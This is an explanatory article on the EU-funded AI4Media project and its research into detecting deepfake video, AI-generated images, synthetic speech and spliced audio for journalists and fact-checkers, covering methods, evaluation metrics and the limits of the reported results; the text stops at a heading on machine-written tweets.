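# AI4Media's research on disinformation and the detection of synthetic media

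## The project, its partners and the problem they took on

AI4Media was a research network that developed artificial intelligence for the European media sector between 2020 and 2024. The European Union funded it, and broadcasters, universities, research institutes and technology companies took part. Part of the network worked on disinformation and built tools to help journalists and fact-checkers recognise synthetic media, which are text, images, audio or video generated wholly or partly by AI. Synthetic media include deepfakes, which are images, videos and audio recordings made or altered with deep learning to look or sound authentic.

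AI4Media began on 1 September 2020 and ran for 48 months, according to its *Final report on dissemination and communication activities* (2024). Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, funded the project under a call for networks of AI excellence centres. Imagga, an image-recognition company in the consortium, gave the total budget as 12 million euros. The Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH) in Thessaloniki coordinated the work. *AI technology for an ethical and trustworthy European media landscape*, the project's entry in the EU's CORDIS research database, describes a consortium of 30 partners (nine universities, nine research centres and 12 industrial partners), with 35 associate members. The entry's list of participants is longer, with 32 names besides the coordinator, but it includes affiliated organisations and some that left during the project.

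Most of the project's work was not about disinformation. The partners worked on new methods of machine learning, on the robustness and fairness of AI systems, and on the analysis of audio and video. They also set up a doctoral academy and gave one million euros to 20 outside projects. By the end they had produced more than 430 publications, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. Industrial partners defined seven use cases that tied the research to practical problems. AI4Media's *Exploring real-world AI applications in Media* (2023) presents several of them with their early prototypes. The Flemish broadcaster VRT wanted an assistant for news reporters, and as part of it gave CERTH's existing image verification tool a new interface. Italy's RAI wanted help with video production and archives, and the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision wanted tools for scholars of broadcasting.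 Other partners worked on computer games, music composition and the moderation of large media collections, and the seventh use case dealt with disinformation.

### The disinformation use case

Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, ran this use case with the Athens Technology Center (ATC), a Greek software company. DW set the journalistic requirements, and ATC integrated the AI components into working software and operated it. The components came from research institutes: CERTH, the French research organisation CEA and Fraunhofer IDMT, a German institute for digital media technology. *Wrapping Up AI4MEDIA*, by DW's innovation team, also lists CNR, Italy's national research council, as a technical partner.

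ATC's part was less routine than it may sound. A new AI function typically leaves the laboratory as code, a software container or a programming interface. Deutsche Welle's *AI for counteracting disinformation* (2022), a section of AI4Media's research roadmap, describes a gap in both knowledge and funding between that stage and a user interface that a non-technical journalist can use.

Deutsche Welle took its definition of disinformation from the researchers Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, who define it as false, inaccurate or misleading information that people deliberately design and promote to cause public harm or make a profit. Disinformation in this sense does not have to involve AI. The European Commission's *An arms race over disinformation* describes a wave of posts alleging that radical Islamists were "invading" Europe's Christmas markets. The videos in those posts were real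 recordings of peaceful demonstrations with a false story attached, while a photo of a market under heavy security was AI-generated. Even a perfect detector of synthetic media would have flagged only the photo.

The use case had two aims, which AI4Media set out on its website. One was to detect synthetic or manipulated items. The other was to trace disinformation narratives, the false or distorted stories that run through many posts over time, together with the accounts and networks behind them. *AI Support Needed to Counteract Disinformation* (2022), by DW Innovation and ATC iLab, phrases each aim as the wish of an imaginary fact-checker. This person wants to know whether a text, image, recording or video might be synthetic, as "additional information for my manual verification process". That goal is modest, since the software supplies one piece of evidence and a human decides. For narratives,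 the fact-checker starts from a keyword such as "Covid-19" and wants to see which stories are circulating, which accounts push them and how they connect. For both aims, the two partners also required the tools to come with understandable information about how they work and how far to trust them.

When the roadmap came out in March 2022, AI tools could already do several narrow jobs. Deutsche Welle's list included reverse image search, the detection of automated accounts ("bots") and the detection of face swaps in photos or videos. But practitioners could not get an analysis of a whole narrative as it moved across platforms and languages, or a detector that covered every type of synthetic media. Even where a deepfake detector existed, a person usually had to suspect a video first and then submit it.

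DW and ATC planned to extend two existing products. Truly Media, which they had developed together, is a web platform where a team of journalists can collect social media posts about an event and verify them jointly. ATC's TruthNest analysed Twitter accounts and looked for bots. *AI4media*, DW Innovation's announcement of the launch in September 2020, says the team wanted to add synthetic image detection, trend monitoring, the classification of users and the detection of similar users. Synthetic image detection fitted best in Truly Media, and the other functions in TruthNest. But TruthNest covered only Twitter, and DW's roadmap listed reliance on one source, with Twitter as the example, among the weaknesses of existing tools. TruthNest would have shown only part of a narrative that began on Telegram and reached Twitter late.

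### MeVer and the WeVerify project

Much of the detection research came from CERTH's Media Analysis, Verification and Retrieval group (MeVer), led by the computer scientist Symeon Papadopoulos. The group's deepfake work predated AI4Media. It had been a partner in WeVerify, a three-year EU project on content verification that ended in November 2021. Jochen Spangenberg of Deutsche Welle (DW) listed the other partners as the software company Ontotext, the University of Sheffield, the news agency AFP, the EU DisinfoLab, ATC and DW itself. CERTH, ATC and DW had therefore already worked together when they divided up the new use case.

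WeVerify's results included a deepfake detection tool, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The partners also extended Truly Media and the Verification plugin, a browser extension that combines many verification tools. DW Innovation's *WeVerify Recap* puts the plugin's users at 57,000 a week and 71,000 a month in early February 2022.

WeVerify and AI4Media overlapped by more than a year, and their results are hard to separate. AI4Media (2021) announced that a webinar in December 2021 would cover CERTH's experience with a deepfake detection service in WeVerify and its plans for the service in AI4Media. *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service* (Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2022), the paper on that service, acknowledges support from AI4Media and an American award. It is fair to say that AI4Media took over a working line of research and carried it further, as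 the successor project vera.ai later did.

### How a deepfake detector works

The word "deepfake" appeared in 2017, when someone used a machine learning algorithm to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. It has since spread to most manipulations of faces and voices. Baxevanakis and colleagues sort the visual ones into five kinds:

- Face swap: the software replaces the face in a target image with a face from a source image. Most freely available tools do this, and MeVer built its service mainly to catch it.
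- Reenactment, or "puppet mastery": the software transfers one person's expressions and facial movements to a video of another, who keeps their own face.
- Attribute editing: a single feature changes, such as the eyes, hair or skin tone, and the rest of the face stays as it was.
- Full synthesis: the software generates a completely new face, often of a person who does not exist.
- Lip-syncing: only the mouth changes, to match an unrelated audio clip.

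These differences matter for detection because each kind leaves traces in a different place. A face swap has a seam between the inserted face and the original head, which a fully synthetic portrait lacks because one generator produced the whole picture.

To spot such traces, researchers usually train a neural network to find the differences between many faces labelled "real" or "fake", rather than writing rules themselves. *Investigating the Impact of Pre-processing and Prediction Aggregation on the DeepFake Detection* (Charitidis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues, 2020) is an early example from MeVer, done within WeVerify. Its training material came from the DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC), a competition launched by Facebook, Microsoft and others, whose dataset had about 20,000 real and 100,000 fake videos.

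The procedure starts with still frames from each video. A separate program finds the faces and cuts them out, with the box around each face enlarged by 30% so that the network can also pick up mismatches between a face and its surroundings. Charitidis and colleagues then rotated, blurred, compressed and recoloured the pictures at random, which makes it harder for the network to succeed by memorising them. For each picture the network produces a score $p$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the face is fake. With the label $y$ equal to 1 for a fake and 0 for a real face, the penalty for that score is the log loss:

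$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

The network's penalty is about 0.1 for a fake with a score of 0.9 and about 2.3 for one with a score of 0.1. The training algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights a little to lower the penalty, and repeats this over many batches of pictures. Because the collection had five fakes for every real video, the researchers drew 16 faces from each real video and four from each fake one. They kept 1,202 videos, half of them real, out of training and used them as a test.

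Much can go wrong in preparing the data for the network. Charitidis and colleagues noticed that face-finding programs also returned hands, necks and random shapes, which then entered the training data as faces. They grouped similar-looking crops from the same video and discarded the small groups, reasoning that mistakes, unlike real faces, usually do not recur from frame to frame. This improved detection on three benchmark datasets. They acknowledged that the method also removes people who appear only briefly. Such brief appearances are rare in research datasets but do occur in manipulated videos online.

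The larger difficulty is generalisation, or how well a detector works on generators, manipulations or subjects absent from its training data. The network learns whatever separates fakes from real faces in its training examples, which could be a feature common to all deepfakes or equally a quirk of the particular programs that made those fakes. Charitidis and colleagues pointed to one published method that relied on artefacts of low-resolution face generation, which may tie it to specific generators. A newer generator without those artefacts would leave such a method little to detect.

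Baxevanakis and colleagues gave a second reason why detectors do worse outside the laboratory. Research datasets consist largely of trimmed clips with a single face, whereas internet videos are longer, with many shots and several people, perhaps only one of whom has a manipulated face. Retraining helps with both problems, but it comes late because nobody can collect examples from a generator before it exists. Papadopoulos told the European Commission, "We had to continuously update our models to detect newly generated images."

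### Balanced accuracy and AUC

The share of items a detector judges correctly can be misleading when the test collection has many more fakes than real items, or the reverse. CelebDF, a collection of celebrity videos that MeVer used, has 590 real videos and 5,639 fakes, so a detector that called everything fake would be right 90.5% of the time. Baxevanakis and colleagues therefore reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real items judged correctly and the share of fake items judged correctly. A detector that called everything fake would get 0% of the real items and 100% of the fakes right, giving it a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

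They also reported AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a detector gives four fake videos the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real videos the scores 0.7 and 0.2. If anything above 0.5 counts as fake, the detector gets three of the four fakes right (75%) and one of the two real videos (50%), for a balanced accuracy of 62.5%. The AUC is the share of fake-real pairs in which the fake has the higher score. That is true of six of the eight pairs here, so the AUC is 0.75. If the cut-off rises to 0.75, the detector gets two of the four fakes and both real videos right, and balanced accuracy rises to 75%. The AUC stays the same because it depends only on the ranking. A detector can therefore rank videos well and still classify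 them poorly if its cut-off does not suit the material.

DW Innovation and ATC iLab wrote that media and fact-checking organisations cannot risk calling a real video a deepfake, or the reverse, but a cut-off that reduces one error tends to increase the other. Neither measure accounts for how rare fakes are, either. If a detector correctly classifies 80% of fakes and 80% of real videos, and is run on 1,000 videos of which ten are fake, it will flag eight fakes and 198 real videos. A flag is much more likely to be correct if journalists submit only clips that already look suspicious, which is how people mostly used these tools in 2022.

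There are three kinds of evidence on how AI4Media's tools performed. In laboratory tests, researchers scored detectors on collections where the right answers were known. Deutsche Welle (DW) and ATC surveyed 19 European practitioners in the first half of 2022 about the support they needed. In newsroom trials, media professionals at DW tried the components in an unreleased lab version of Truly Media.

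## Laboratory tests of deepfake video detection

MeVer's deepfake detection service takes the web address of an image or video and returns one score for the whole item. Because its neural networks score individual faces, much of the service consists of finding the right faces in a video and combining their scores.

### From a web address to a score

Baxevanakis and colleagues built the service as a chain of steps:

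1. The service downloads the video from a social media platform or file-sharing site.
2. It splits the video into shots. To find the cuts, it takes one frame per second, measures how much each frame differs from the next, and looks for sharp jumps.
3. It searches up to 64 frames per shot for faces and cuts them out with a 30% margin.
4. It groups the faces in each shot by resemblance, so that each group should contain one person. As in the group's 2020 method, it drops small groups, here those that turn up in fewer than 20% of the shot's frames.
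5. Five neural networks score every remaining face, and the service averages the five scores.

All five networks build on EfficientNet, a common family of image-recognition networks. Three add a transformer, a component that weighs different regions of the picture against each other. The researchers trained four on the Facebook challenge dataset (DFDC) and the fifth on WildDeepFake, a collection of deepfakes from video-sharing sites.

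The service then has to turn many face scores into one. It takes the mean score for each person in a shot, then the highest of these means in each shot, then the highest shot score in the video. If $p(f)$ is the averaged score of face $f$, and $g$ is one person's group of faces in shot $s$, the final score is

$$S=\max_{s}\;\max_{g \in s}\;\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{f\in g}p(f)$$

Taking the maximum group score can reveal a single altered face in a long video. Suppose a video has 20 groups of faces, one altered with a mean score of 0.9 and 19 real with mean scores of 0.1. The average over all groups is 0.14, which would strongly suggest that the video is real, but the maximum is 0.9.

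The same rule makes false alarms more likely in videos with more faces, because one mistake is enough to cause one. If each real group had a 5% chance of scoring above 0.5, and the mistakes were independent, a real video would set off a false alarm 5% of the time with one group, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Actual mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the same person in the same light tends to cause the same error, so the increase should be slower. Crowd scenes are still a plausible weakness. CERTH-ITI's *Model Card* (2022), a short document on the service's uses and limits, warns that blurry faces can cause false positives and that background faces count as much as any others. The interface shows a score for each face and opens at the highest-scoring shot, so a journalist can see whether the alarm comes from the speaker or from a blurred passer-by.

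### Results on three collections

Baxevanakis and colleagues tested the service on three collections, next to a publicly available detector from the company DeepWare.

| Collection | Balanced accuracy, MeVer | Balanced accuracy, DeepWare | AUC, MeVer | AUC, DeepWare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildDeepFake | 84.94% | 66.96% | 0.937 | 0.865 |
| CelebDF | 82.75% | 77.54% | 0.926 | 0.949 |
| FaceForensics++ | 70.31% | 68.77% | 0.771 | 0.768 |

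The best result, on WildDeepFake, is the least informative about new material, because one of the five networks had been trained on that collection. CelebDF is a fairer test, since none of the five had been trained on it. On CelebDF, DeepWare had the higher AUC but the lower balanced accuracy. DeepWare ranked the videos better, but the cut-off of 0.5 suited MeVer's scores better, and a different cut-off might have reversed the order in balanced accuracy. The researchers also ran DeepWare on videos prepared with MeVer's own method, which differed slightly from that of DeepWare's developers. This evidence is too weak to call the MeVer service the better detector.

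FaceForensics++ contains 1,000 real videos and 4,000 fakes, made by applying four programs to each real video. The service did reasonably well on the two programs that replace a person's identity, with a balanced accuracy of 86.20% on DeepFakes and 78.40% on FaceSwap. It was not far above guessing on the two that change only expressions, with 59.02% on Face2Face and 57.65% on NeuralTextures. The 70.31% for the whole collection is the average of these four figures.

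Baxevanakis and colleagues attributed the gap to a lack of expression swaps in the training data. Visual quality does not explain it, since they described the fakes in FaceForensics++ as visibly worse than those in newer collections. A low score is therefore of little use as evidence to a journalist who suspects that someone altered a speaker's expressions. Deliberately altered inputs could also reduce the service's accuracy to chance.

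### Running the service outside the laboratory

The group also had trouble downloading videos. Its first download program managed about 50 kilobytes a second, so a 10-megabyte clip took about three and a half minutes. High-definition versions give more accurate results but take longer to download. A program derived from the first reached about 700 kilobytes a second. Platforms could also slow down or refuse requests from CERTH's public IP address, so the group routed its downloads through the anonymising network Tor. It found no solution for Facebook videos, which it could rarely download without a user's login.

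The researchers kept the code and the trained networks private and gave access only to trusted partners on request. They wanted to make it harder for people to study the detectors in order to defeat them, and they lacked the computing power for heavy public traffic. Approved users could reach the service through the Verification plugin, and the service was also part of Truly Media. Because of the restriction, outside researchers could not download the networks and test them.

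CERTH-ITI makes up for some of this in the model card, where it states that the service cannot detect manipulated audio, fully synthetic faces or edits to anything other than faces. It recommends the service for identity swaps rather than expression swaps, and gives a limit of 12 minutes and 50 shots for long videos. The card lists journalists among the main intended users, but Baxevanakis and colleagues considered this version suitable for people with technical experience and planned simpler ones for journalists and managers.

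### A detector that may answer "unsure"

A detector with a cut-off of 0.5 labels a video "fake" whether it scores 0.52 or 0.99, although the lower score indicates little confidence. In 2023 CERTH tested a detector that could decline to answer in doubtful cases (Foteinopoulou, Coccomini and colleagues, 2023, *Second generation of Human- and Society-centered AI algorithms*). CERTH argued that detectors look for traces of particular manipulation programs, and that traces common to all deepfakes may not exist. If so, detectors will inevitably miss some deepfakes, but they can at least be reliable when they do give an answer.

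The team trained a small network on face images from ForgeryNet, a collection that covers 15 manipulation methods. The network learned to tell real faces from five of these methods and to tell the five apart. The team set aside a tenth of the images for a technique called conformal prediction, which uses examples with known answers to decide how confident a network must be. For a face $x$ and a possible label $y$, the method computes

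$$s(x,y)=1-\hat{p}(y\mid x)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the network assigns to the label. A low $s$ means that the label fits well. The researchers choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$ and find the threshold $\hat{q}$ that roughly a share $1-\alpha$ of the set-aside faces, with their true labels, do not exceed. For a new face, the detector keeps every label with $s \le \hat{q}$. If no label qualifies, it answers "unsure"; otherwise it goes by the most probable label. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a label needs a probability of at least 0.7. A face with 0.55 for "real" and the rest spread over several methods would get "unsure".

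Conformal prediction guarantees that the labels it keeps include the correct one with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. This holds only if new faces come from the same distribution as the set-aside ones. Deepfakes from an unfamiliar program do not, so only a test could show whether the method helps with them. The results below are for faces from FaceForensics++, which the network had not trained on.

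| Faces and detector | "Real" | "Fake" | "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faces, no "unsure" option | 97% | 3% | – |
| Fake faces, no "unsure" option | 49% | 51% | – |
| Real faces, with the option | 87% | 0.3% | 12% |
| Fake faces, with the option | 27% | 13% | 61% |

The option cut the share of fakes passed as real from 49% to 27%, but the share correctly flagged also fell, from 51% to 13%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a "fake" verdict gains in reliability, which in turn depends on how common fakes are. Suppose that 10% of the faces are fake. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a "fake" verdict is right. Without the option it is

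$$\frac{0.10\times0.51}{0.10\times0.51+0.90\times0.03}\approx 0.65$$

and with the option

$$\frac{0.10\times0.13}{0.10\times0.13+0.90\times0.0031}\approx 0.82$$

These two figures are calculated from CERTH's published confusion matrices (the tables of right and wrong answers); CERTH did not report them itself. In a batch of 10,000 faces, correct flags would fall from 510 to 130 and false flags from 270 to 28. About 1,690 faces would be labelled "unsure", and about 36% of those would be fake, compared with 10% of the whole batch. An "unsure" label is therefore a mild warning, and a newsroom would be wrong to treat it as no result.

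The benefit is much smaller on some other datasets. On CelebDF, the same calculation gives 25% without the option and 27% with it, and the detector answered "unsure" for 38% of the real faces. On DFDC, the detector still classified 54% of the fakes as real with the option. The experiment scored single face images with a network that the MeVer service does not use, so none of these percentages apply to the service.

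### Identifying the manipulation method

If detectors look for traces of particular programs, training them to name the program might improve detection. Foteinopoulou and colleagues cited earlier evidence that it does. CERTH then tested the idea on a larger scale, using six datasets, and *Final Version of Human- and Society-centered AI algorithms* (Sebe, Formentini and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The team trained two versions of each of four types of network. One version only separated real from fake, while the other also named the manipulation method, a task known as attribution. For the comparison, if the second version named any manipulation method, its answer counted as "fake".

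All the networks performed almost perfectly on FaceForensics++, the collection they had trained on, with AUCs of 0.988 or more, and the attribution versions were slightly ahead. On CelebDF, the simple real-or-fake versions did better, scoring between 0.62 and 0.71, compared with 0.55 to 0.61 for the attribution versions. The team's explanation was that a single "fake" class contains more varied examples, which pushes a network towards more general features.

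However, some of the gap may come from the scoring. To get one score from an attribution network, the team used the probability of the most likely label. A face with a probability of 10% for "real" and 30% for each of three manipulation methods would therefore get a fake score of 0.3, although the total probability of manipulation would be 90%.

More worryingly, the study found that networks that had learned to recognise a manipulation method in one dataset often failed to recognise it in another. Networks trained on FaceForensics++ recognised between 3% and 26% of the DeepFakes manipulations in CelebDF. For FaceSwap, accuracy was below 1% when networks were trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on the FakeAVCeleb dataset, and vice versa. Scores this low could be partly because the networks assigned fakes to the wrong method rather than classifying them as real, or because the datasets used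 the same name for different software. But the pattern held for other methods too, and the researchers suspected that differences in cameras, compression, lighting and resolution were responsible.

Better training data improved the results. Networks trained on DF-Platter, a newer dataset, recognised at least 98% of the face swaps made with the program FSGAN in FakeAVCeleb, and 63% to 69% of those in ForgeryNet. The team also tried contrastive training, which teaches a network to represent faces from the same method similarly and faces from different methods differently. This modestly improved some of the larger networks. On CelebDF, the best AUC with contrastive training was about 0.62, well below the 0.71 that the best real-or-fake network had reached without it.

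CNR, the Italian partner, worked on the design of the network. Its researcher Davide Coccomini spent two months at CERTH on an AI4Media exchange, and the collaboration produced MINTIME, a detector designed to handle several people in a video together. Coccomini, Caldelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *AIMH Lab Approaches for Deepfake Detection* that it looks for anomalies within frames and over time, and takes into account the size of each face in the frame. The network's internal weights can also indicate which person was altered.

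On ForgeryNet videos with more than one person, the stronger version of MINTIME reached an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.809 for a general video network that the team trained in the same way. After training only on fakes that replace a person's identity, MINTIME still classified 84% of videos correctly when the fakes kept the identity and changed something else. When it was trained on the second kind of fake and tested on the first, it classified 64% correctly.

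### Videos from online platforms

All these tests used research datasets, and even WildDeepFake was supplied to the detectors as prepared face images. Le, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 51 deepfake detectors but tested only the 16 that had publicly available trained networks and were claimed to work on unseen datasets. Sebe and colleagues mistakenly cited the study as showing that all 51 had an AUC below 70% "in the wild". Baxevanakis, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2025) repeated the error in *Do DeepFake Attribution Models Generalize?*

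In the corrected results, none of the 16 detectors had an AUC above 0.70 when Le and colleagues ran them on 513 real and 1,383 manipulated clips from Reddit, YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok. Two of them had averaged about 98% on fakes that the researchers made themselves with known tools. An earlier detector from CNR, which had an AUC of 0.951 on DFDC, was among the better ones on the online clips but also stayed below 0.70. Some detectors had F1 scores above 84%, a measure that combines the share of fakes found with the share of flagged clips that are actually fake. However, because so many of the clips were fake, a program that called every clip fake would also have scored 84%.

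The study chose 16 detectors whose developers had claimed that they generalise, so a random sample of published methods might have done worse. But it left out commercial detectors with private networks, which might have done better, and it did not include the MeVer service.

In 2025, Baxevanakis, Schinas and Papadopoulos extended CERTH's attribution study with a fifth network and a second training set, the large and varied ForgeryNet. Accuracy was around 90% on ForgeryNet and between 67% and 76% on other datasets. The disadvantage of attribution also shrank. They still expected "highly unreliable detection" in real-world use, especially for videos very different from the training data.

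The six datasets behind that conclusion date from 2019 to 2023 and consist of altered faces. Good scores on them are therefore weak evidence of how well detectors handle the video generators of 2026, some of which create an entire scene, including the people, from a written description. Such videos lack the seam left by a face swap. The MeVer service of 2022 did not cover fully synthetic faces, and the great majority of the 51 detectors that Le and colleagues reviewed targeted face swaps or reenactment.

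## Laboratory tests of image, audio and text detection

Many image generators leave faint, regular patterns that people cannot see but a neural network can learn to detect. These patterns can help identify fully synthetic images, which lack the seam left by a face swap. AI4Media's researchers tested how well detectors of these patterns worked on new subjects and new generators, and looked for similar traces in speech and text.

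### Unfamiliar subjects and generators

Foteinopoulou and colleagues describe a CERTH study that tested detectors on subjects absent from their training data, such as churches for detectors trained on faces. The fake images came from StyleGAN2 and Latent Diffusion. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images by competing with a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones. Latent Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image.

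CERTH also tried selecting fake training images by quality. It scored each one and kept the best rather than picking at random, assuming that fakes with few obvious flaws would lead the network to rely more on traces that do not depend on the subject. The table shows AUCs for StyleGAN2, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUC, random fakes | AUC, best-quality fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
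| Faces | Animals | 0.891 | 0.948 |
| Faces | Churches | 0.775 | 0.835 |
| Animals | Faces | 0.618 | 0.664 |
| Animals | Churches | 0.891 | 0.865 |
| Churches | Faces | 0.537 | 0.594 |
| Churches | Animals | 0.586 | 0.671 |

All of these detectors had a perfect AUC on the subject they were trained on, so an ordinary test on that subject would not have revealed any weakness on other subjects. Choosing the best fakes helped in five of the six cases, but the detector trained on churches was still close to guessing on faces.

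The detectors may have learned the characteristics of a photo collection as much as those of a subject. The church photos came from a collection with lower resolution and quality than the face and animal collections. In the Latent Diffusion tests, a detector trained on random fakes of bedrooms scored 0.997 on churches, which came from the same collection as the bedrooms, but only 0.521 on faces.

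Changing the generator lowered scores more. A detector trained on StyleGAN2 images of all three subjects scored 0.999 on that generator and 0.605 on Latent Diffusion. One trained only on Latent Diffusion scored 0.592 on StyleGAN2. A detector that CERTH trained on both generators scored 0.999 on each.

### A detector small enough for a phone

Journalists sometimes have confidential or sensitive pictures that they cannot send to an outside service. A detector that runs on their own phone avoids this problem, but it has to be small. CERTH compressed its network from 23.9 million parameters (internal weights) to 11.4 million.

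Its method, InDistill, combines two common techniques, knowledge distillation and pruning. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a large "teacher", and pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. The teacher's intermediate layers are normally wider than the student's, so the student cannot copy them directly. InDistill first prunes them to the student's width, then trains the student to reproduce them on a schedule that allows for how hard each layer is to learn.

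Compressing the detector to make it portable reduced its accuracy on StyleGAN2 images only from 99.5% to 99.2%, and the AUC stayed at 0.999. Compression does not correct a detector's weakness on images from other generators. CERTH then built a prototype Android app that analyses a stored picture and shows a verdict with a confidence score. The app was for GAN images, and the published comparison covers only StyleGAN2.

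### RINE

MeVer's best-known image detector from the AI4Media years is RINE ("Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks"). Koutlis and Papadopoulos built it on CLIP, a large OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions (*Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-blocks for Synthetic Image Detection*, 2024). An earlier detector, UFD, put a simple classifier on CLIP's final layer. RINE also uses CLIP's earlier layers, which carry more of the fine visual detail in which generators leave traces. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) cites several other studies that found useful cues in those layers.

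CLIP stays frozen, meaning that training does not change its weights. A picture passes through 24 processing blocks, and RINE takes a summary of 1,024 numbers from each. A small trainable network turns every summary into a new set of features. RINE then learns how much each block should count for each feature. If $x_{l,k}$ is the value of feature $k$ at block $l$, and $a_{l,k}$ is a learned importance score, the combined feature $v_k$ is

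$$v_k=\sum_{l=1}^{24} w_{l,k}\,x_{l,k}, \qquad w_{l,k}=\frac{e^{a_{l,k}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{24}e^{a_{j,k}}}$$

The weights for a feature are positive and add up to 1, so $v_k$ is a weighted average. For example, three blocks with values of 4, 1 and 0 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give 2.3. A second small network and a classifier turn the combined features into a probability that the picture is fake. Training minimises the log loss together with a contrastive term, here applied to two classes, real and fake.

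Koutlis and Papadopoulos trained RINE on real and fake images of cars, cats, chairs and horses, with all the fakes made by one generator, ProGAN. Training took about eight minutes on one graphics card. Over 20 test sets, RINE averaged 91.5% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for UFD, the best earlier method. Retraining UFD on the same four subjects, instead of its original 20, raised its average only to 81.6%.

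The researchers also tested RINE with parts removed. Average accuracy across three versions, trained on one, two and four subjects, fell from 89.8% to 80.8% without the intermediate layers and to 87.3% without the learned importance scores. Access to the layers therefore mattered much more than the scores.

The 91.5% probably overstates accuracy somewhat. Koutlis and Papadopoulos tried dozens of combinations of settings and kept the highest-scoring ones, apparently based on results from the test sets themselves. The 20 sets also include three variants each of two generators, Latent Diffusion and Glide. Average accuracy fell to 82.7% when the researchers randomly blurred, cropped, compressed and added noise to the test images, and such damage is routine online. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) assembled 600,000 images, some of them shared through three social networks,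 because processing on those platforms can degrade the cues that detectors need.

Accuracy fell much further on images from commercial generators. On a separate collection, RINE trained on ProGAN images had an accuracy of 34.2% on Midjourney images and 21.1% on DALL-E 3 images, although it had reached 95.0% on an early DALL-E model in the main test. Training it on Latent Diffusion images instead raised accuracy to 92.4% on Midjourney but only to 47.2% on DALL-E 3. RINE generalised well across the 20 test sets, but even there the results depended on which generators the sets contained.

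### SPAI and the frequencies of real images

After AI4Media ended, members of MeVer tried to make detection less dependent on particular generators. *Any-Resolution AI-Generated Image Detection by Spectral Learning* (Karageorgiou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025) bases detection on the frequencies in an image. Low frequencies make up its broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies its edges and fine texture. Generators distort these frequencies in different ways, whereas real images offer a more stable reference.

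The SPAI detector first trains on real images with some of the frequencies hidden, to learn how the visible and hidden parts normally fit together. According to *FiSeR* (2026), it then checks a new picture by comparing representations of the original, a low-frequency version and a high-frequency version. An unusual relation between them suggests that the image was generated. SPAI analyses the picture in patches and combines the results, so it can handle any resolution without shrinking the picture. Shrinking tends to erase the traces of generation.

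SPAI's AUC across 13 recent generators was 5.5 percentage points higher than the previous best method's. Karageorgiou and colleagues also stress that SPAI performed consistently, whereas several other detectors did very well on some generators and failed badly on others.

### Synthetic speech

Fraunhofer IDMT and CERTH began their work on synthetic speech by reviewing six public collections of training data, most of which they found poorly suited to detection research. WaveFake, for instance, has almost 118,000 fake utterances in a single female voice, so a detector trained on it might learn to recognize that voice rather than synthetic speech. Other collections came without details of the synthesis programs used. In a 2022 position paper, the partners called for recordings balanced by gender and dialect, with each synthetic voice paired with its natural equivalent. The successor project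 vera.ai took on the job of generating such a dataset.

CERTH trained its detectors on ASVspoof 2019, a collection built to test the security of systems that recognise speakers by voice. Some of its synthesis programs were also undisclosed. Foteinopoulou and colleagues report results for a detector called a Conformer, which takes in a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is from moment to moment. Some of the detector's components pick out short local patterns, and others relate distant parts of the recording.

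CERTH used 11,000 recordings, half real and half synthetic, and set aside 2,000 for testing. It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the detector misclassifies the same share of real speech as of synthetic speech. The basic model had an equal error rate of 10.8%. Hiding random parts of the spectrograms, trimming recordings and adding noise during training lowered it to 9.7%. Starting from a network already trained for speech recognition gave 9.3%, and combining both approaches gave 8.01%.

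A later CERTH detector uses a simpler network. It cuts the spectrogram into patches, converts them into frequencies with a Fourier transform, applies learned weights and converts the result back. Its equal error rate was 7.75%, compared with 13.60% for the same design without the frequency step. Sebe and colleagues say it slightly outperformed CQCC-ResNet, a published system, but CQCC-ResNet's rate was slightly lower, at 7.69%. Two other published detectors, AASIST and RawNet2, had rates of about 1.1%, so CERTH's speech detectors were well behind the best of their time even in laboratory tests.

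### Microphone traces and splices

Someone can also falsify a speech without AI by splicing together real recordings of a person. A detector of synthetic speech can't identify this kind of fake because every word is genuine. Fraunhofer IDMT looked for the splices using the traces that microphones leave in recordings, since each microphone model strengthens some frequencies and weakens others.

Background noise hides these traces. Moderate noise reduced the accuracy of earlier methods for identifying the recording device from about 99% to 36%. Fraunhofer IDMT and its collaborators treated the spectrogram as an image and cleaned it with a network designed to remove noise from photographs. They tested this on recordings from 21 mobile phones with artificial noise added. At the highest noise level, cleaning the test recordings raised the accuracy of one method from 36.0% to 57.5%, and cleaning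 the training recordings as well raised it to 83.6%. The system can only choose from a fixed set of phones, so it would misidentify a recording from any other phone.

Finding a splice does not require a name. The method divides a recording into short windows and has a network describe the microphone traces in each as a list of numbers, $e_w$. It then measures how much the description changes from one window to the next:

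$$d_w = 1-\frac{e_w\cdot e_{w-1}}{\lVert e_w\rVert\,\lVert e_{w-1}\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge, so a large jump suggests a change of device. Repeating the measurement with the windows slightly shifted locates the cut more precisely. On recordings without noise or compression, the method had a balanced accuracy of 96%, compared with 86% for the better of two older methods, although both had an AUC of 0.95. The estimated position of the cut was off by at most about 0.012 seconds. The method should fail when the two joined recordings come from the same model of phone, because their traces would match.

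### Machine-written tweets

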